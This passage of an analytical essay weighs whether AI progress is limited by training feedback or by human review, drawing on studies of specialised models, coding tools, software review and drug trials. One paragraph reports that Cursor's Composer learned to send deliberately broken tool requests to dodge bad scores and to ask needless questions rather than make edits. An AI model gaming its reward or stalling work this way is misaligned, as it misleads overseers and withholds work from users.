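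On four of the programs, Kim and colleagues also trained the student on a large existing set of attempts that people had checked. That raised its average from 40.69 to 47.91 per cent, while LearnWeak raised it to 55.20 per cent. Choosing corrections that matched the student's mistakes helped more than having people check the training examples.

But the student doesn't learn nearly as well from corrections of another model's failures. When Kim and colleagues trained it on the failures of UI-TARS, a different small model, its score in the spreadsheet program fell from 28.07 to 22.70 per cent, whereas training on its own failures raised the score to 41.13 per cent. A firm that changes its base model should therefore run the whole process again, but this takes only hours of computing and very little human time.

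A better teacher didn't help much either. In the spreadsheet program, Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 63.83 per cent of tasks and the usual teacher on 51.06, yet both produced a student that scored 41.13. This is evidence against the idea that distilled models improve whenever frontier models do. Once a teacher is good enough, the student's size or the choice of tasks may limit how well the student performs. Adding more rounds eventually made the student worse in the two programs where Kim and colleagues tested this.

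The general models remained well ahead overall, with 79.53 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and 76.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the trained student beat both in Gimp. LearnWeak shows that specialising can be fast and need almost no human judgement when a capable teacher exists and success is visible on the screen. It doesn't show that the method would work for tax advice, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

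### Advice for a frontier model

A firm can also specialise a model it can't retrain. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write advice for larger ones. For each task, the small model (the advisor) writes a few sentences, the larger model reads them and answers, and a scoring rule marks the answer. RL then makes the advisor more likely to write useful advice, while the larger model's parameters stay the same.

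In a test on US tax returns, Asawa and colleagues trained the advisor on 75 examples, with GPT-4.1 mini as the larger model. They then gave its advice to GPT-5.2 without further training, and GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent. The test had only 25 returns, so the gain amounts to about five more correct, but it shows that specialised knowledge can survive a change of base model, because any model that can read plain English can use the advice.

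Some of that knowledge becomes worthless as frontier models improve. Asawa and colleagues trained another advisor to help translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. On a similarity scale out of 100, the advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. GPT-5 without advice scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini with it. A firm that had spent a year collecting translators' corrections for the older model could have got the same improvement by switching to the newer one.

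Training an advisor did not significantly improve results in mathematics. Asawa and colleagues say this is because the larger model already knew everything the advisor could learn. However, they tested this with GPT-4o mini, which was far from the frontier by 2026, so the advisor may have been too weak at mathematics to help. Either way, specialised training adds value only if it supplies something the general model lacks.

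A general model lacks knowledge of individual people's preferences, for example. In another test, five imaginary users each wanted film or book reviews of a different length, and nothing in the request revealed it. Even a very capable model couldn't know that one user wanted 50 words and another 800. After training, the advisor matched the preferred lengths almost perfectly when paired with GPT-4o mini, and it also helped GPT-5. 827a's argument works best for this kind of knowledge. But a real user could state the length they want, and many other preferences are also easy to write down.

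### What Cursor learns from its users

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key or rejects it by continuing to type. In Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, this decision supplies the training score. Jain gives a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

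$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an update to Tab and collect data for the next one. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so about 33 million come in during two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model improved mainly by showing fewer bad suggestions, which is useful but doesn't show that it had learned to write better code.

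Composer, Cursor's agent model, does longer tasks, and users' feedback on it is harder to interpret. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that turns users' responses into scores and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These are small gains for a process that can run several times a day, and Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches of data.

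Training on users' decisions can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by making a broken tool request on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was dropping and changed the scoring rule. People had to work out what had gone wrong, but they didn't have to judge millions of edits.

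Feedback comes quickly for both products because programmers make a decision within seconds or an hour, and they have to make it anyway to get their work done. Feedback may slow down as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect that agents might return to the user only every few hours, so there would be fewer verdicts, though each would cover a complete result. In the earlier formula, $f$ would fall and $g$ would rise. It is unclear which change will be larger, and for software that takes weeks to build, a user may not know whether it was any good until much later.

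Cursor also made large gains without more user feedback. Composer 2.5 uses the same open base model as Composer 2, and The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) attributes the improvement to changes in training. Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks and inserted short text hints where the model had made a mistake. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the model matched those two frontier models on coding benchmarks, including one of Cursor's own.

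An outside comparison in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* is a little less favourable. Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings, but GPT-5.5 beat Composer at a very high setting. Composer cost $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting cost $4.14. For many customers that price difference will matter more than a few points on a benchmark, which gives some support to the idea that people will choose specialised models. But automatic checks work best in coding, so Composer's rapid progress is weak evidence about progress in fields without them.

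### Customer service as a test

Customer service is a better test, since no program can fully check whether an answer was helpful. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers customers' questions by chat and email. The company measures Fin's resolution rate, the share of conversations it settles without a human employee. For most of Fin's history, general models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the answers. *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that Intercom switched nearly all its English chat and email to its own model, Apex, in March 2026.

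| Date | Average resolution rate | Main source of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2023 | 23% | General model (GPT) |
| October 2024 | 51% | General model (Claude) |
| March 2026 | 67% | Switching from Claude to Apex |
| September 2026 | 76% | Apex |

The first and third figures come from VentureBeat, the second from Fortune (2024) and the last from Salesforce (2026), which bought the company in September. The rate rose by about 0.9 points a month between October 2024 and March 2026, and by about 1.6 points a month over the next five and a half months. So progress sped up after the company began using its own model. Under 827a's argument, it should have slowed down.

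The table doesn't prove that Apex caused this. Fin's customers, instructions and help articles also changed over those years, and all the figures come from the company or its new owner. A resolution rate can also mislead, because a customer who gives up may look like one who got an answer. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Apex with RL on real outcomes and tried to teach it to distinguish a solved problem from a frustrated customer.

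Apex's advantage over general models appears fairly small. In Intercom's tests it resolved 73.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 71.1 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A general model with Fin's instructions and documents would therefore have done almost as well, at about five times the cost. Apex started from an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so much of its ability came from somebody else's general training.

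At Fin's size, human verdicts arrive very quickly. By the same standards as in the website example, detecting a difference between 71.1 and 73.1 per cent takes roughly 16,000 conversations, half with each model. Fin handles over two million a week, so it reaches that number in less than an hour and a half. It can do this because it pools conversations from thousands of firms. A firm that trains a model on its own gets feedback slowly, and a small one that answers 100 questions a week would need about three years.

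The company, since renamed Fin, says that Apex 2.0 has 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than the first version, thanks to a stronger base model and new training data. It doesn't say how much each contributed. To find out, it could train the old base model on the new data and the new base model on the old data, then test both on the same conversations. If most of the gain came from the new base model, customer service AI would be improving mainly because general models are improving.

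### How much work do specialised models do?

Nearly all of one product's English chats and emails is a lot of work, but we can't infer from it what most people use. Usage counts from services such as OpenRouter can't settle this either, because they leave out Apex, which is available only inside Fin, and probably miss a lot of other specialised use. People who talk to Fin also don't choose a model, since the company they bought something from has chosen it for them.

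Premise 3 is therefore strongest for narrow work that a firm does millions of times, where a cheaper model saves a lot of money and the firm collects feedback through the product. For varied work, a general model is more attractive because training and maintaining a separate model for every task is expensive. Even then, the general model may have had plenty of specialised training, because its developer buys feedback from lawyers, doctors and accountants.

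Cursor's next step suggests that specialised and general models may not stay separate. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the company was training a model from scratch, about as large as Opus and GPT, with ten to twenty times more computing than its earlier models. Cursor intends to make it useful for more than coding. If it succeeds, programmers who now use a specialised model will be using a general one again without changing products.

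## Where do bottlenecks arise in software?

Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and get people to use the result, whether programmers use a specialised or a general model. Software is the hardest test for 827a's forecast because developers can train models on code by running tests, so a shortage of training feedback should matter less here than in any other applied field. If useful progress is slow even in software, the cause is probably something other than that shortage.

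Suppose a bakery wants customers to order birthday cakes on its website. Someone has to specify what the order form should do, such as whether it accepts same-day orders. A programmer or an AI agent writes the code and tests it. The programmer then asks colleagues to accept the change by opening a pull request, and one of them reviews it and merges it into the main program. The bakery releases the new version, and customers either use it or keep ordering by phone.

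### How much can faster writing help?

Say the job takes 100 hours before release to customers: 20 to specify, 30 to write, 15 to test, 20 to review and 15 to release. If writing becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 hours and the whole job takes 73. Delivery is then $100/73 \approx 1.37$ times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

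Here $p$ is the share of the total time spent on the step that speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that step becomes, and $S$ is the speed-up of the whole job. Even if writing took no time, delivery would be only $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times faster.

The share of work spent writing code varies a lot between teams. Dubach (2026) puts it at 25 to 35 per cent of the work of delivering software. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, he also cites monitoring data in which the median developer codes for 52 minutes a day, about 11 per cent of a 40-hour week. If writing code is 11 per cent of the work, making it instant would speed up delivery by only 12 per cent.

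Amdahl's law describes one job at a time and assumes that the other steps take as long as before. But a programmer can start the next change while the last one waits for review, so a team's output depends on its slowest step. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 30. If the team writes ten times faster, it produces 200 changes a week, but output rises only to 30 and the other 170 wait for review.

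Trials that time whole tasks show how much of the speed-up from AI remains when all the work is counted. METR (2026) has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

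The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger.

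### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. The company sells a customer-support platform and lets its engineers spend as much as they like on commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

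The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold when months without any output are included.

Other things also changed at the company during those months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. Their preferred model has the form

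$$\log y_{it} = a_i + m_t + \beta A_{it} + \gamma \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests developer $i$ opened in month $t$. The term $a_i$ captures the developer's usual level, and $m_t$ captures anything that affected everyone that month. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI and 0 if not, $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of AI-written lines the developer had accumulated by the previous month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation.

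The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.11, so starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent. The estimate of $\gamma$ is 0.025, so each doubling of accumulated AI-written lines is associated with about 1.7 per cent more output. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together give 1.46 times as many pull requests, well below the raw figure of 2.09.

The accumulated part may be overstated, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who hadn't yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

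The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests the engineers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Pull requests for new features rose 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes rose 2.6-fold at April 2026 levels of use. However, the data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, an estimate consistent with no effect. The older code also uses older technology, so age itself may not be the cause. Either way, a firm whose business depends on a program from 2012 should expect a smaller gain than this company's average.

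### What happened to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Human reviews also became thinner. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while about half continued to get an approval without any comment. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the whole:

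- Pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold ($3.1 \times 21/39$).
- Pull requests without one rose about fourfold ($3.1 \times 79/61$).
- Pull requests that no human reviewed at all rose about ninefold ($3.1 \times 32/11$).

People did more careful reviewing than before, but far too little to keep up with the growth in output. If the company had kept its old standard of review, its output might have grown by about 1.7 times instead of 3.1.

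Human review also became slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. If review in the cake-ordering example took 24 hours instead of 20, the whole job would take 77 hours, and the speed-up would drop from 1.37 to 1.30. Before the rollout, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

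Less human review hasn't visibly harmed the code so far. The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, though it is a poor measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier.

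But these short-run measures wouldn't capture undiscovered security holes or designs that make next year's changes harder. The company is also not typical, and he and his colleagues describe its results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

The evidence on review from public code is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. This gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code have also declined. *On Autopilot* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written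 by a person together with AI close without any explicit review.

But AI-written code doesn't always wait longer than human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) reports that pull requests from all the agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because people give agents small, well-defined tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review on AI-generated code, while He and colleagues found no difference. Review seems to become a bottleneck when the volume is high and the changes are large, not simply because an AI wrote them.

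### From code to customers

After a change is merged, it still has to become part of a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to releases. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot coding tools, and looked for traces that other AI tools leave in public code.

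The study matched each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer who didn't, and used the second developer's activity from exactly one year earlier as the comparison. Activity from the same year might have hidden part of the effect, because the second developer could have been using AI privately. The estimates below compare output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with output in the 11 weeks before it.

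| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

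The last column adds up the effects of the three kinds of tool, giving the headline figures of 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. The effects come from partly different groups of developers, with the autocomplete figures from 2022 and the others from 2025. The release figure also leaves out any indirect help from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

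The percentages average each developer's gain, so people who write little code have a large influence on them. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but total commits rise by only 11 per cent. Interactive agents raised commits by 62 per cent among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217 per cent among the least active.

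Developers weren't randomly assigned the tools, and they may start using a new one just as they enter a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23 per cent. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109 per cent rise for interactive agents, but not most of it.

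To explain why the gains shrink, the paper uses a model in which every step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the previous step's output grows by a factor $G$ while human effort stays fixed, output at the next step grows by

$$G' = \left[\theta G^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

$\theta$ measures how strongly a step depends on what the previous step delivers. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra material from the previous step can make up for a lack of human effort. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, so extra code is an even poorer substitute for human effort than in Amdahl's law.

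Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later steps predicts a 9.1 per cent rise in releases, close to the 10 per cent that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the predicted rise would be only about 9.4 per cent. In this model, a tool that only writes code had almost reached its limit by 2022. Agents did better because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests.

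The model is highly simplified. It uses the same two numbers at every step, and those numbers were fitted to just five measurements. Releases are also an imperfect measure of useful output. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month will make 12 releases a year however much each one contains. Some of the missing gain may therefore have gone into making releases larger or better, which the count doesn't measure.

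App store data indicate whether people use the extra software. Releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of Chrome browser extensions more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026, and releases of Android apps recovered from a long decline. But total use of new apps and extensions in their first three months, measured by ratings on the iPhone and by downloads in the other two stores, was flat or falling in all three.

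The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings within three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps did little for consumers, which may slightly overstate the case. If the number of new apps rose from 50,000 to 100,000 a month, the number that got at least ten ratings rose from about 10,500 to 14,000. The data also leave out software that firms write for themselves and improvements to existing apps, so they would miss the support platform's extra features.

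Flat use could mean that most of the new apps are poor. It could also mean that good ones are hard to find, since people have limited time and app stores can put only a few apps at the top of a list. Better training data would help with the quality of the apps but not with finding the good ones.

### Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

Reviewers do some of their work only because models still write code with faults that tests don't catch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions from three of the projects. It didn't tell them who had written each one. Of the 296 solutions,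 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree about human work either. They accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were between a third and a half of their test scores.

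Some rejected solutions were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

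OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests can also reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at a small set of solutions that the grader had failed, covering 27 problems, and found valid ones for only one problem.

827a's forecast depends mainly on whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which would fit the forecast. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The study is clear evidence that tests overstate usefulness, but its estimates are too uncertain to establish that usefulness is improving more slowly than test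 scores.

### Can teams reorganise around the bottleneck?

Amdahl's law allows a larger speedup if a team can also shorten the other 70 per cent of the work. In the cake-ordering example, suppose AI also halves the time for testing and review, from 35 hours to 17.5. The whole job then takes 55.5 hours, which makes delivery 1.8 times faster instead of 1.37.

The company that He and colleagues studied did something similar late in the study, when it began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and its overall delays fell. Managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86 per cent when they started using AI. Similarly, firms took years to benefit from office computers because they first had to reorganise the work and train their staff.

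In the GitHub data, AI is also moving into later steps. Autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent, because they prepare the whole request themselves. AI also helps developers respond to reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost* cites a study in which developers at Google used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. That share is small, and the tools studied may now be out of date.

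Review is also meant to ensure that more than one person understands the code. An AI reviewer can find a bug in the bakery's order form, but if no employee has read the code, nobody will know why the form rejects orders after noon. An AI could explain why if the reason is in the code or the notes, but if the baker only mentioned it in conversation, someone has to remember it.

The AI-assisted port of Bun to the programming language Rust shows how fast software work can go when people don't have to read every line. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and the port covered a reported 535,496 lines in 11 days. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 1,070 hours, or 12 people reading full-time for all 11 days. Most of the confidence in the result must therefore have come from something other than line-by-line human review.

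The existing tests are the most likely candidate. A port should change the code but not what it does, so a test that runs some JavaScript and checks the result works on both versions. Where there was no test, anyone could run the same JavaScript on both and check the new version's result against the old one's. The old program also served as a very detailed specification, and Bun already had users. Of the steps from request to use, a port therefore mostly needs writing, testing and a much lighter review.

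The team could measure how much the tests contributed by hiding a random half of them from the agents, repeating the port, and then running the hidden half. If the new version passed nearly all of the hidden tests, the old code would have been enough of a guide. If it failed many, the port's speed would depend on years of human work on the tests. We couldn't then expect the same speed on a project without such tests, like the bakery's order form, which also has no older version to copy.

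### Scarce training feedback or scarce review?

A shortage of training feedback would limit the quality of first drafts, but drafts don't seem to have been the bottleneck in the GitHub data. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better models. In another study, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with the tools, but output at their company also kept rising until the study ended. The gains shrank at review, release and adoption, where a person has to approve the work or decide to use it.

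The maintainers' rejections are the best evidence for 827a's side, because tests don't measure style and fit, so people have to judge them. Better training on such judgements would also make review quicker, and doubling the number of changes a reviewer could safely approve in an hour would have the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. But software already has an enormous public record of what maintainers accept, which AI developers can reuse for every new model, whereas an hour spent reviewing the bakery's order form helps only with that form.

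The evidence from software therefore fits a shortage of human review of finished work much better than a shortage of training feedback. The limit on review is partly a choice, since a company can accept code that nobody has read. But the company can't yet know how much work that code will take to repair, because the closest study of a company doing this ended after ten months.

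## Where do bottlenecks arise in medicine, law, drug development and robotics?

A software team learns within seconds whether its code passes its tests, though it may wait years to learn whether a design was sound. Most other fields have no check that is both quick and reliable, and a reliable one can take from minutes to years.

A person steering a robot arm through a virtual-reality headset can complete 15 to 25 training demonstrations an hour, according to Robotics Center's *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation*. In a recent trial of the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, researchers compared patients' skin after 16 weeks (HealthDay, *EADV*, 2026). The lung drug rentosertib, which a company found and designed with AI, entered its final trial in September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects the first results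 in December 2029.

| Work | Time to a trustworthy verdict | Who gives the verdict | Can an AI developer obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a unit test | Seconds | A program | Yes, as often as it likes |
| Robot picking up an object | 2.5 to 4 minutes (Robotics Center) | An operator or a camera | Yes, but each attempt needs a robot |
| Web page | Minutes | Customers or paid raters | Yes |
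| Treatment for psoriasis | 16 weeks (HealthDay) | The patient and a doctor | Only with access to medical records |
| Contract or lawsuit | Weeks to years | The other side or a court | Seldom, because most records are private |
| New lung drug | Over three years for the final trial alone (Proffitt) | Patients' bodies, then a regulator | Only through the company that runs the trial |

The times for tests, web pages and law are rough estimates. The robot figure is how long a demonstration takes, and a robot's own attempt may take longer.

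Experts can usually give an opinion long before the outcome is known. A senior lawyer can mark up a contract in an hour, and developers already train models on such opinions. So a long wait for the outcome does most harm where experts predict it poorly. Drug development is the extreme case. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who studies the industry's productivity, notes that about 90 per cent of projects fail in people, though presumably nearly all of them had worked in animals and cells.

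### Are ideas for new drugs scarce?

827a claimed that the drug industry already has more ideas than it can pursue. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* supports this by pointing out that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. (Formation Bio is a drug company and has a commercial interest in the argument.) Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, agrees that "ideas were never the scarce thing". He cites the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who counted more than 100 drug programmes aimed at each of the eight most popular targets (the molecules in the body, usually proteins, that drugs act on).

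But the crowding also suggests that good targets are in short supply. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. According to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials do fit their locks, which turn out to be the wrong ones. 827a is therefore right about molecules, but the industry is still short of reliable knowledge about which targets drive a disease.

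### What is faster discovery worth?

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software picked out the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. The company's chief executive told reporters that AI gets the company to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will win approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years after the software picked out its target.

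The dates that Proffitt gives allow us to divide up the last four years:

- recruiting 320 patients takes 26 months;
- treating the last patient takes 12 months;
- analysing the results takes a month;
- preparing the application takes three months;
- the regulator's review takes six months.

Recruitment takes more than half of the time. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics are taking part, so each needs to recruit only about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites or finding a better way to recruit patients might save a year. The 12 months of treatment are harder to shorten, because the trial measures how much patients' lungs decline over a year. That alone rules out the one-year path from idea to prescription that 827a doubted, at least for this disease.

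Faster discovery could save an average drug about two years. That is the difference between the midpoints of two ranges from Insilico Medicine (2026), which puts ordinary early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years and its own at 12 to 18 months. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) puts clinical trials at about seven years and more than a billion dollars per drug. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, puts average development time at 12 years. If his figure includes discovery, 1.75 years remain after ordinary discovery and trials for everything else, such as animal tests and the regulator's review.

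Narasimhan also hopes AI could raise the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from 8 to 12 per cent. The table compares that gain with faster discovery.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 |
| AI cuts discovery to 1.25 years | 10 | 8 |
| Discovery takes no time at all | 8.75 | 8 |
| The success rate rises by half | 12 | 12 |

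Saving two years matters a great deal to someone with a fatal lung disease, but it doesn't permanently raise the number of drugs approved each year unless hospitals can run more trials. A higher success rate gives 50 per cent more drugs from the same trials. A model could therefore be extremely useful without shortening any trials, if companies used it to avoid testing drugs that were going to fail. This is the best reply to the argument that AI can't help much because trials are slow.

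Narasimhan thinks AI could cut development to about eight years within a decade. Even instant discovery wouldn't achieve that, so he must expect savings in the later stages too. Some of those savings have begun. Waight's *Cash in as the pharmaceutical industry gets an AI boost* quotes Mene Pangalos, a former research head at AstraZeneca, as saying AI is taking "a year or two" off research or development. Waight adds that companies can now write documents and submissions in a few months, down from about a year.

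### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 is a small study that mainly tests safety, Phase 2 gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 tests this in many more patients. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Their success rate was 80 to 90 per cent in Phase 1, compared with about half for drugs in general, but only about 40 per cent in Phase 2.

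Whether 40 per cent is an improvement depends on the comparison. Boston Consulting Group considers it ordinary, but the research firm PitchBook compares it with an industry average of 29 per cent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook also says that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If 40 per cent means four successes in ten, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a rate of 45 per cent, also from limited data. By the standards used in the website example, it would take about 140 Phase 2 results to distinguish a true rate of 40 per cent from one of 29 per cent, so drug companies will need years to find out whether their AI methods have improved the odds.

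It also matters which trial phase AI improves. Regulators approve about 12 per cent of drug candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials, 50 pass Phase 1, 20 pass Phase 2 and 12 win approval. If AI raises only the Phase 1 pass rate, to 85 per cent, then 34 drugs pass Phase 2 and about 20 win approval, but companies have to run 85 Phase 2 trials instead of 50. If AI instead raised the Phase 2 pass rate from 40 to 68 per cent, companies would get the same 20 approvals from the original 50 trials. That would require AI to find better targets as well as better molecules.

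A better molecule can still make a large difference to patients. Software from the company Schrödinger, which combines physics simulations with machine learning, helped design zasocitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent of those on deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target. In Koller's terms, zasocitinib is a much better key for a known lock. Takeda, which now owns it, expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first quarter of 2027. Whether this counts as a success for AI is debatable, since Schrödinger did such work long before the current boom and didn't call it AI.

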